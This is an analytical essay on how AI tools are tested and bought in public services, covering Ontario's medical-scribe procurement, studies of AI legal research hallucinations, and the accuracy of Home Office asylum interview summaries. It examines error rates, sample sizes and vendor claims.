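For the accuracy test, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their tools offline and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The auditors used the evaluators' comments to count how many vendors had each kind of error, but didn't test the tools themselves.

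| Error | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Key mental-health details missing in at least one test | 17 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Hallucination | 9 |
| Key mental-health details missing in both tests | 6 |

All 20 vendors made at least one of these kinds of error. The hallucinations included referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes recorded that the doctor had found "no masses", or that the patient had anxiety, when neither had come up in the recording.

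The audit's chart of these errors counts only the six vendors that missed mental-health details in both tests, but it appears to count a vendor as hallucinating if it did so even once. This makes omissions look like the rarest error. Counted the same way as hallucinations, they were the most common, as they were in the Tortus study. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting where Auditor General Shelley Spence presented the audit, repeats the lower figure of six.

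These figures count vendors rather than notes. Each vendor submitted two notes, so the 12 vendors with a wrong drug could have produced anywhere from 12 to 24 faulty notes out of 40. Eleven vendors missed the mental-health details in one note and six missed them in both, for a total of 23 of the 40 notes.

Unlike the Tortus doctors, the auditors didn't grade the errors by severity, but a wrong drug in a medical record can clearly do harm. It's harder to say how often these tools get drugs wrong in general, because every vendor worked from the same recordings and one indistinct drug name could account for many of the 12 errors. The audit also reports no comparison with doctors writing notes from the same recordings.

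### What two recordings can show

Testing a tool on two recordings can expose it as very unreliable, but a clean result on both is only weak evidence that it is reliable. A tool that makes a serious error in one consultation in five has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of making none in two recordings. For a tool that makes a serious error in one consultation in 20, the chance is 90%.

The test is even less useful for choosing between vendors. Suppose one tool makes a serious error in 10% of consultations and another in 30%, and their errors are independent. On two recordings, the worse tool will do at least as well as the better one 57% of the time.

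Without a live demonstration, vendors could have processed each recording several times or altered the notes, as the Auditor General of Ontario points out. If a tool gets a drug wrong in 60% of runs, and the runs are independent, five attempts have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of producing at least one note with the right drug. A vendor could submit that note and truthfully say that nobody had edited it. The auditors don't report that any vendor did this, and given the number of errors, many probably didn't.

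More recordings or a live demonstration alone would not have changed the outcome. The evaluators found serious errors with only two recordings, but all 20 vendors still got onto the list because accuracy counted for so little.

### Bias controls described but not tested

To earn the ten points for bias controls, vendors had to describe their organisation's processes for reducing bias. They didn't have to submit test results, so a vendor could earn points for a well-written policy without measuring whether its tool treated patients differently. The auditors' main worry was that the software would mistranscribe people with unfamiliar accents.

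Supply Ontario has agreed to require results from bias tests in future AI purchases. This will help only if someone examines the results critically. The same audit covers a face-recognition service that Ontario bought to verify people's identities online, whose vendor did supply test reports. One, from 2022, described its own sample of 214 people as "too small". Another covered tests of the defence against faked faces, but only on people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The responsible ministry didn't challenge either report, and at the time of the audit it had no plan for more representative tests.

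### How the government and doctors responded

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, defended the note-takers, arguing that doctors make the final decisions and that the tools save them about five hours of clerical work a week (CP24, *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*, 2026). He also stressed that the errors came from tests, which he described as the stage "where we're reviewing the various scribes" (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*).

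These errors didn't reach a patient's record, but the province later approved all 20 vendors whose tools had made them, and the audit mentions no retest before approval. The tools may have improved since. Participants at the C.D. Howe meeting noted that the products change quickly and that the findings apply to versions in use up to summer 2025. Without new tests, nobody can tell whether a vendor has fixed its errors or introduced others.

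The minister's point about doctors also depends on them checking the notes. OntarioMD's guidelines told them to, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had done so. Spence recommended making this confirmation compulsory. That would at least create a record of who approved each note, although a doctor could still confirm a note without reading it carefully.

Supply Ontario accepted four of the five recommendations addressed to it and part of the fifth, but its replies are weaker than that makes them sound.

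| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy | Disagrees |
| Set minimum scores for these criteria | Agrees, for future AI purchases |
| Make users confirm that they have reviewed each note | Agrees to explore whether this is feasible in future purchases |
| Obtain outside security reports every year | Agrees, and has put this in all current contracts |
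| Require bias test results or run its own bias tests | Agrees to require results from vendors in future |
| Make live demonstrations mandatory | Agrees to "consider" them |

It defended the weights by saying that the mandatory and scored requirements together gave enough emphasis to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. The failure of the mandatory requirements weakens this argument. Every vendor had attested that its tool produced comprehensive notes, but 17 of the 20 tools then left out key details in at least one test.

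Minimum scores matter more than weights because a tool that misses a minimum can't make up for it with a high score elsewhere. Supply Ontario's agreement to set them is therefore its most valuable concession. However, it did not promise in any of its replies to retest the 20 approved tools for accuracy or bias. The Auditor General's office follows up on its recommendations after two and five years, so its first check will come in 2028, the year the current arrangement expires.

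Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI note-takers, think the press focused too much on hallucinations. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argue that the most significant finding was the reliance on vendors' unverified claims. Doctors had been assured that approved tools met provincial requirements, and many would reasonably have taken that to mean someone had checked. Raza and Spithoff want independent verification in place before Supply Ontario buys a much bigger system, a shared, province-wide electronic record for primary care.

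In *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, an investigation published a month after the audit, Vescera (2026) reported that one approved vendor's site carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist. This is another reason for caution about vendors' claims.

Other critics object to the tools themselves. *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) urges patients to refuse consent, partly because a clinician's review doesn't guarantee an accurate note. Participants at the C.D. Howe meeting, many of them from drug, device and insurance companies, generally thought investing too little in healthcare AI was the greater risk, provided safeguards keep up.

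Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded body, offered free one-year licences for AI note-takers to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, and over 10,000 registered within two weeks. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians called the tool valuable and roughly three-quarters reported saving time. These benefits are a good reason to use note-takers, but wide use also increases the need for testing. The programme has covered more than 11.5 million patient encounters, so if one draft in 1,000 contained a serious error, doctors would have to catch about 11,500 faulty drafts.

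### England's guidance, before and after July 2026

The Auditor General's report cited England as an example of stricter practice. In April 2025, NHS England, which runs the health service there, told hospitals and clinicians to use only note-takers registered as Class I medical devices with the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reports that adopters also had to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks and assess the effects on data protection.

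Class I registration doesn't mean that anyone independent has tested the tool, because only devices in Class IIa and above need certification from an outside body. NHS England's registry of suppliers, which opened in January 2026, also relies on suppliers to certify themselves. NHS England checks that their submissions are complete but doesn't endorse any of them. England asked vendors for more than Ontario did, but it also relied heavily on their own declarations.

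Even the registration requirement has since changed. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published new guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which does not class a tool as a medical device if it only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. Classification depends on what the manufacturer says the product is for. In one of the guidance's examples, an identical summariser counts as a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Occasional hallucinations don't change a product's classification by themselves, although the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against them. A tool that invented an order for blood tests, as some did in Ontario, could therefore remain outside the device rules.

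The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that summarising involves judging what is important, which can influence a diagnosis even if the tool never suggests one. The college also expects that individual clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates are also dismayed that doctors must now judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

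The change probably makes little difference to testing before use, since Class I registration never required an independent test. It matters more once the products are in use, because makers of plain summarisers no longer have a legal duty, as makers of medical devices do, to monitor their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA. They must still meet the NHS's clinical safety standard, which covers all its digital products.

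Organisations that buy the tools are now responsible for much of the checking. The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health* tells them to ask for evidence on the rates of errors and omissions, and to confirm that the product works for people with different accents. They should also collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A pilot can last up to four months and doesn't exempt the supplier from any requirement. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter from NHS England and the MHRA to health service leaders, adds that contracts should give buyers the right to audit compliance and address performance problems, including when the underlying AI model changes.

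This is good advice, and Ontario could adopt most of it. But the guidance leaves each organisation to define its own measures of accuracy, so two hospitals could judge the same product by very different standards.

### A better acceptance test

An acceptance test decides whether a product is good enough to buy. For a note-taker, the test should use recordings that no vendor has heard, because vendors may already have tuned their tools on public sets such as PriMock. Clinicians should write down in advance what each note must contain, such as the drug, the dose and any mention of self-harm, and which errors count as serious. The buyer should run the tools itself or watch the vendors do it, using the version and settings that doctors will get. It should also include some recordings more than once.

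The recordings need to cover conditions known to cause trouble, including phone calls, background noise and several people in the room. For a counterfactual test of bias, actors with different accents could perform the same script, with slurred speech or an interpreter in some versions.

The number of recordings depends on the error rate the buyer will accept and on the rule for passing. The table shows the chance that a tool passes under three rules, assuming errors are independent.

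| Tool makes a serious error in | 2 recordings, no serious errors allowed | 59 recordings, no serious errors allowed | 181 recordings, up to 4 serious errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 consultation in 5 | 64% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 consultation in 20 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 consultation in 100 | 98% | 55% | 96% |

If a test uses 59 recordings and allows no serious errors, a tool that makes a serious error in one consultation in 20 has only a 5% chance of passing. But a tool that makes a serious error in only one consultation in 100 would also fail nearly half the time. If the test uses 181 recordings and allows up to four serious errors, the weaker tool still has a 5% chance of passing, while the better one has a 96% chance.

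First-line checks in the Tortus study cost £10 a note. At that rate, reviewing 181 notes from each of 20 vendors would cost about £36,000, plus the cost of making the recordings. A single clinic could hardly justify this, but a province buying for thousands of clinicians could, and it could share the results with other provinces. It could also save money by trying every tool on ten recordings first and fully testing only those that do reasonably well. Live demonstrations are practical too, since Canada Health Infoway's advisers took part in them when choosing vendors for the national programme.

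A tool that fails on accuracy should not get onto the list, whatever its other scores. The buyer can then choose among the tools that pass by scoring price, training and local presence. To check whether the accuracy standard is realistic, the buyer could have a few doctors write notes from the same recordings.

The contract should require the vendor to announce changes to its model or prompts and let the buyer repeat the test. To repeat it, the buyer will need to have kept the recordings secret or make new ones. Once the tool is in use, someone independent of the vendor should, with the patients' consent, compare a sample of real notes with the audio.

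The buyer should also publish each vendor's results. Ontario's doctors can choose among 20 approved vendors, but the audit doesn't name the 12 whose tools recorded the wrong drug.

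## Independent tests of AI legal research tools

Ontario could have made a proper accuracy test a condition of getting onto its list. Researchers who aren't buying a product can't set such a condition. They need the vendor's permission or an ordinary subscription to test it, and they see only what the product shows its users. Studies of AI legal research tools show how much researchers can still learn this way.

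An AI legal research tool takes a lawyer's question in plain English, searches a database of legal material and writes an answer with citations. The two companies that dominate the American market, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both launched such tools in late 2023. LexisNexis released Lexis+ AI in October, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, released Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in November. In January 2024 Thomson Reuters added Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers.

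In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that AI-Assisted Research cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that the vendors had offered no clear evidence for such claims, and tested whether they were true.

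### How retrieval-augmented generation works, and how it fails

The vendors based their claims on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching for relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Software converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the documents in the database with the closest embeddings, often combining this with a keyword search. It may then filter the matches and extract passages before putting the text into the prompt for the model to answer.

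Without retrieval, a model asked when the Supreme Court decided an obscure case may produce a plausible but wrong year. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system finds the court record and gives it to the model along with the question. This helps, but errors can occur both in retrieving the record and in generating the answer.

The search can find the wrong case because legal texts that sound alike can be unrelated. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. When Magesh and colleagues asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by another judge in which the plaintiff was named William Luther.

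The search can also find a case that no longer applies. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars as current law, but the case it cited in support had overturned that rule.

The model can misread a case even when the tool retrieves the right one. In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated that the Supreme Court had counted collateral as a return of part of a fraudulent loan, when the court had held the opposite. In another, it attributed a defendant's position to a court that had only described that position.

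All these errors can come with a real citation, so LexisNexis's promise could be true in the narrow sense that every link leads to a real case. A lawyer can detect an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Westlaw's tool sometimes made this harder by repeating a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to overruled cases but left the accompanying sentences in place.

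### The Stanford study

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions about American law. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 were about differences between courts or recent changes in the law. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise. One of these was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

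The researchers preregistered the study in March 2024, putting the questions and the method on record before collecting results. Preregistration prevents researchers from quietly dropping the questions that a tool gets right. They had tried one question beforehand and reworded a few during the test, but leaving out the reworded ones made little difference to the results.

The graders first judged whether an answer was correct. If it was, they checked whether the cited sources supported it.

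| Answer | Citations | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Support the answer | Accurate |
| Correct | Don't support the answer | Hallucinated |
| Correct | Missing for key points | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| Refused or irrelevant | Not graded | Incomplete |

This definition of hallucination is broader than the one for summaries because it also covers answers that faithfully repeat an overruled case.

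A fourth person, using only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and gave the same grade as the original 85.4% of the time (kappa 0.77). Agreement was much higher than among the doctors who assessed summaries of discharge letters in Flanders, perhaps because sorting a whole answer into one of three grades is easier than judging each detail.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
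|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. The difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to be chance. With 202 questions, the 95% Wilson interval for the hallucination rate is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw.

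Part of that difference may come from answer length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to contain a mistake. If every word carried the same risk of error, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated in about 26% of its answers at Westlaw's length, which would account for roughly half the gap.

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), which describes the study's chart. This suggests that retrieval helps, but the comparison is rough because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have led it to guess more often.

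They also compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved, to work out what went wrong. Some answers had several causes.

| Cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

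Westlaw often found useful material but misread it, so a stronger model would probably have helped it most. Lexis+ AI had more to gain from better search. A single hallucination rate would not show this difference.

The tools did surprisingly well on questions with false premises, which Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected. The test questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues don't claim that the hallucination rates they measured apply to lawyers' everyday queries. The study is strong evidence that RAG had not eliminated hallucinations in 2024, but much weaker evidence of how often a typical user would have encountered one.

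### The dispute over access

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). In a statement carried in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it wasn't designed to do.

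The objection was partly fair, because a tool that searches practice guides can't be expected to match one that searches all of case law, and the "nearly zero" claim had been about AI-Assisted Research. But Thomson Reuters had prevented the fairer comparison by denying the researchers access to that product. It now granted access, and they ran their questions between 23 and 27 May. AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as the product they had tested in its place.

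Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Westlaw would have scored only 67% even if every incomplete answer had counted as accurate, so more generous grading of those answers can't fully explain the difference. Easier questions from customers might explain the rest, but outsiders can't check this because only the vendor knows what its customers ask.

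LexisNexis used the first version in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) advertised a rate of accurate answers more than three times that of the Thomson Reuters product. But the company told Law360 Pulse that its own research had found a lower hallucination rate, Lerner reported.

Dahn encouraged customers in his post to compare products for themselves. Large law firms can do this, but their findings may stay private. Magesh and colleagues mention that Paul Weiss, a firm with over $2 billion in annual revenue, evaluated the legal AI tool Harvey and published no results.

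### Later tests

These rates are now out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to describe older versions.

In October 2025, Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published a larger comparison with practising lawyers. Its *VLAIR* put 200 questions about American law to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Accuracy made up half of the score, and an answer with any incorrect element did not count as accurate.

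The AI products scored higher than the lawyers. A press release from Alexi gives its accuracy as 80% and the lawyers' as 71%. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products, including ChatGPT, scored within four points of one another. On 200 questions marked right or wrong, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the products. The results do cast doubt on the assumption that a specialised legal product must be much more accurate than a general one.

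Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders appear in the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to make the industry's tools look better than they are. The Vals report also gives no error rate for the current Lexis and Westlaw tools.

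Two other studies appear in Sargeant (2026), a review of AI in the British justice system published in *Artificial intelligence & justice*. In one, a randomised trial published in 2026, 137 American law students did six legal tasks using the RAG tool Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Both tools made the students more productive on five tasks and improved the quality of their work on at least four. But the students sometimes oversimplified the law, and those using o1-preview occasionally cited invented cases.

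The other study, from 2025, shows how much a tool's accuracy depends on its search. Academics built a RAG tool for insolvency law in England and Wales, which raised GPT-4's score on their questions from 21% to 47%. Their best version, with the newer GPT-4o, reached 55%. Only 24% of the cases the tool retrieved were correct, and it found only a third of those it should have found. Stronger models may have improved on these scores since, but they still can't apply cases that the search fails to retrieve.

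### What outside testers can't see or hold fixed

Outside testers see the questions they type and the answers they get. Magesh and colleagues could also see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not which passages had reached the model. They didn't know the vendors' prompts, how many documents the software passed to the model, or how closely a document had to match the query. They could suggest likely causes for an error, but couldn't test them by changing one setting at a time.

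They also had to paste in every question by hand because LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated queries. This is one reason they asked only 202 questions. Running each one several times would have multiplied the work.

The product can also change mid-test. Lexis+ AI's answers changed noticeably during the study, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this came from a new underlying model or from LexisNexis's own engineering. Sargeant notes that developers often replace models with little notice and withdraw the old ones. A vendor can also change the prompt, the filters or the document collection while keeping the same model. Even if the product stays the same, a new judgment can make a previously correct answer wrong.

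A tester can't stop the product from changing, but could ask a fixed set of questions at the start and end of a study, and again every few months. Comparing the answers would reveal a large change, though not its cause.

Reusing questions creates another problem, because testing a closed product means sending the questions to its vendor. The vendor could correct those particular answers without otherwise improving the tool, and published questions can also end up in a model's training data. Magesh and colleagues therefore published only a random half of their questions. If a later version did much better on the published half, one of these things may have happened. But with 101 questions in each half and a hallucination rate around 17%, the gap would need to exceed about 10 percentage points to stand out from chance. The vendors have also received the unpublished questions, since the researchers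 typed them into the products.

### Justice tools with no public evaluation

Sargeant's review, commissioned by the Nuffield Foundation and published in July 2026, covers tools in or close to the British justice system, mainly outside criminal law. It lists 45 tools, including some for courts, advice charities and members of the public, but no Lexis or Westlaw products. Sargeant found a published evaluation for only seven. Another 37 had none, and one had a trial in progress.

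According to the review's text, 22 of the 27 tools already in use have no public evaluation, although its appendix table lists 23. Vendors and public bodies may have run tests without publishing them, but unpublished tests are little help to someone who wants to challenge a decision or to another organisation considering the same tool.

The published evaluations often don't measure errors directly. The evaluation of a document-review tool in the business courts was a survey of lawyers, 85% of whom said it didn't save costs. For Caddy, an assistant for Citizens Advice staff, the government reported that 80% of answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, but didn't publish how it defined "good enough".

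Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025, but Sargeant found no published evaluation of Copilot in the courts. The closest substitute is a survey of staff at the Department for Business and Trade, in which 22% said they had noticed a hallucination and 43% said they hadn't. These figures don't measure the error rate, because staff can't report the hallucinations they miss, which are the most dangerous ones.

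Only 13 of the 45 tools disclose what type of model they use. Seventeen are described as having a person review the output and ten as having no such review, while for the other 18 it is unclear. Sargeant found no evaluation of a tool in use in Britain that checked whether human review works, and no British study of how AI affected the people whose cases it helped to process.

She recommends quick, repeated tests alongside slower independent studies, so that evidence can keep up with changes to the tools. Quick tests suit low-stakes internal uses best. Where a tool directly affects someone's rights or the outcome of their case, she thinks independent evaluation should come before use, however fast the technology changes. Three of the seven published evaluations were the government's assessments of its own tools, and two of those three tools help Home Office staff decide asylum claims.

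## Asylum interview summaries at the UK Home Office: from pilot to full use

The two asylum tools with published government evaluations belong to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of a claimant's interview into a short summary for the caseworker who will decide the claim. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about the claimant's country by finding and summarising the ministry's notes. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants a ban on AI in immigration decisions.

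A single missing fact can decide an asylum claim. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, a caseworker first decides whether it is more likely than not that the claimant has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that would cause them to fear persecution, and that they do fear it. The caseworker then decides whether persecution is reasonably likely if the claimant returns. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, stresses that caseworkers must consider every material fact.

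Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and such a fact may appear only once. The opinion cites research in which language models gave too little weight to the middle of a long text and handled implied meaning poorly. A claimant who is ashamed or afraid may only imply the most important part of their story.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the summariser on live claims. The pilot ran in two eight-week phases, both in the same two decision-making units, which the ministry chose because they were available.

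| | May–June 2024 | September–October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with summaries | 60 | 45 |
| Caseworkers without summaries | 15 | 15 |
| Survey responses from those with summaries | 26 | 6 (left out of the analysis) |

Over both phases, caseworkers logged 334 cases in the group with summaries and 95 in the comparison group. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The caseworkers recorded these times themselves, and the evaluation doesn't explain how the ministry assigned people to the groups.

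Of the 26 survey respondents, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought the summary contained the right amount of information. Six respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries, though with so few responses the 95% Wilson interval for that figure runs from 11% to 42%.

The summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users interviewed said that they saved little time as a result, presumably because a caseworker who doubted a date had to search the whole transcript for it.

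The pilot was also too small for a proper test of bias. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the Home Office acknowledges it had too few cases to test every characteristic. If about half of all claims succeed, groups of 334 and 95 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 16 percentage points in success rates. For a nationality that makes up a fifth of the cases, the gap would have to be about 36 points for the same chance of detection. A counterfactual test could have used the same transcripts to look for differences in the summaries themselves.

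Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the errors in the summaries were spread across nationalities and languages. This matters because most claimants speak through an interpreter or in a second language, and a model may summarise some of the resulting transcripts less accurately than others.

The policy search tool had a separate pilot, with 50 caseworkers using it and 30 in a comparison group. It saved an average of 37 minutes per case. The Home Office measured its accuracy by asking users. 79% were confident that its answers matched the official notes, and 5% were not. Like the staff survey on Copilot, this method misses errors that users didn't notice.

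### Removing the bad summaries first

Technical specialists read each summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had missing information, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. This was a sensible precaution in a trial that affected real people, but it greatly limits what the pilot can show about decisions.

To measure decision quality, the Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from each group. A similar share in each group met its standard, and the reviewers did not attribute any of the faulty decisions to the tool. The evaluation concludes that the tool "did not impact on decision quality", but the evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions reviewed or the share that met the standard.

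In the pilot, caseworkers saw only summaries that a specialist had approved. Suppose that a bad summary adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a faulty decision. If 9% of summaries are bad, using them all would add 1.8 points to the overall rate of faulty decisions. The pilot would have shown almost none of this increase, because almost no bad summaries reached a caseworker. Across tens of thousands of claims, it would affect hundreds of people.

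The pilot would probably have missed the increase even without the filter. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11.8% takes about 4,700 decisions in each group. Even if reviewers had examined all 429 logged cases, they would have had a good chance of detecting a rise only if it went from 10% to more than 20%.

The trial was also short. The logs contain only about three cases per caseworker in each phase, so caseworkers had little time to form a habit of trusting the summaries. People may rely on a tool more after it has been right many times.

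The Home Office acknowledged these limits, calling the pilots small and warning that the two units might not be typical. It recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring it closely and evaluating it again afterwards. It is therefore fair to judge the rollout by those recommendations.

### Full use, and 203 sampled summaries

By April 2026 the published evidence had barely changed. When an MP asked about the error rates of AI tools in asylum casework, the minister for border security and asylum gave only the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). The minister added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the pilot's methods. A week later, on 27 April, the summariser went into use across asylum casework.

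The Home Office then had its subject matter experts check a sample of summaries. The results became public through freedom of information requests. Illingworth (2026) gives the counts in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a post in the newsletter Slow AI.

| Result of the first review | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 139 | 68% |
| Failed | 45 | 22% |
| Not explained | 19 | 9% |
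| Total | 203 | 100% |

If the sample was random, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 17% to 28%. The rate itself could change because of the 19 unexplained summaries, which reviewers may have flagged without failing or may not have finished marking. If all 19 were failures, the rate would be 32%.

Any summary that fails or that a reviewer flags goes to a second review. The experts failed 30 of the 56 summaries they reviewed at this stage. If the 56 included all 45 that had failed the first time, the second reviewers passed between 15 and 26 of those. Reviewers disagreed a lot about whether a summary was acceptable, though no more than doctors do when reviewing clinical notes.

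Those 30 are 15% of the 203. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group as saying that 22% and 15% of summaries were unfit for use across the two stages. Adding these figures would count some summaries twice, because most or all of the 30 are also among the 45. If the second review is more reliable than the first, the better estimate is 15%, with an interval of about 11% to 20%.

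That estimate could still be too low. The procedure corrects summaries that were wrongly failed, but it misses those that were wrongly passed, because summaries that pass without a flag don't get a second review. The experts could fix this by re-reading a random sample of the 139 passes, as testers should do with sentences that a judge model has passed.

### A missing fact can't fail a summary by itself

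The marking form has five criteria. In a reply that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office said that a summary fails if experts find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency with the facts in the transcript. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary includes the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score doesn't make the summary fail.

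Suppose a woman describes two arrests, one at a student protest and one after she joined a banned party. A summary that mentions only the protest could score full marks for consistency because everything in it is true. It might also look useful because it includes where she comes from and roughly what she fears. The second arrest could decide her claim, but omitting it would make the summary fail only if an expert thought the omission made the whole summary useless.

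Experts may well reach that conclusion about the worst omissions, so the rule partly accounts for them. But if omissions are as common here as they were in the Tortus study, a pass rate that doesn't require relevance will make the tool look better than it is.

The simplest remedy would be to set a minimum score for relevance. The experts would also need a list, written beforehand, of the facts each summary must contain.

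### Why 9% and 22% are hard to compare

Open Rights Group takes the sampling results as evidence that the tool does worse in full use than in the pilot. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance. If the pilot produced about 334 summaries, the confidence interval around its 9% is roughly 6% to 13%, which doesn't overlap with the sampling results' 17% to 28%. But the two checks differed in several ways.

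| | 2024 pilot | April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Technical specialists | Subject matter experts |
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or low consistency |
| Cases | Two units that were available | Casework across the system |

The pilot's check covered accuracy and important omissions, while the later check covered usefulness and consistency, so a summary could pass either one and fail the other. Experts in asylum law may also notice problems that technical specialists miss. The prompt or the model may have changed between 2024 and 2026, but outsiders can't tell because the Home Office won't release the prompt.

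The pilot's 9% was a poor guide to how often the ministry's own experts would reject a summary in full use, but the figures don't show that the tool got worse. The Home Office could find out whether it did by having the same experts mark some of the pilot's summaries and some recent ones on the same form, without knowing which were which.

### The size of the sample

Critics emphasise an estimate that experts checked only about 0.3% of the summaries. Illingworth explains that the estimate multiplies an average of 17,515 cases a month by four to get a total of about 70,000. The tool went into full use only on 27 April, so by the end of July the total was probably nearer 55,000 and the share checked nearer 0.4%. The Home Office hasn't published the number of summaries it produced, and some of those cases may not have had one.

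The low percentage checked hardly affects the estimate of the overall error rate, because a random sample of 203 gives nearly the same confidence interval whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000. How the Home Office chose the 203 matters more. If it took them from a few experienced teams or from short interviews, the result could be misleading however many it checked.

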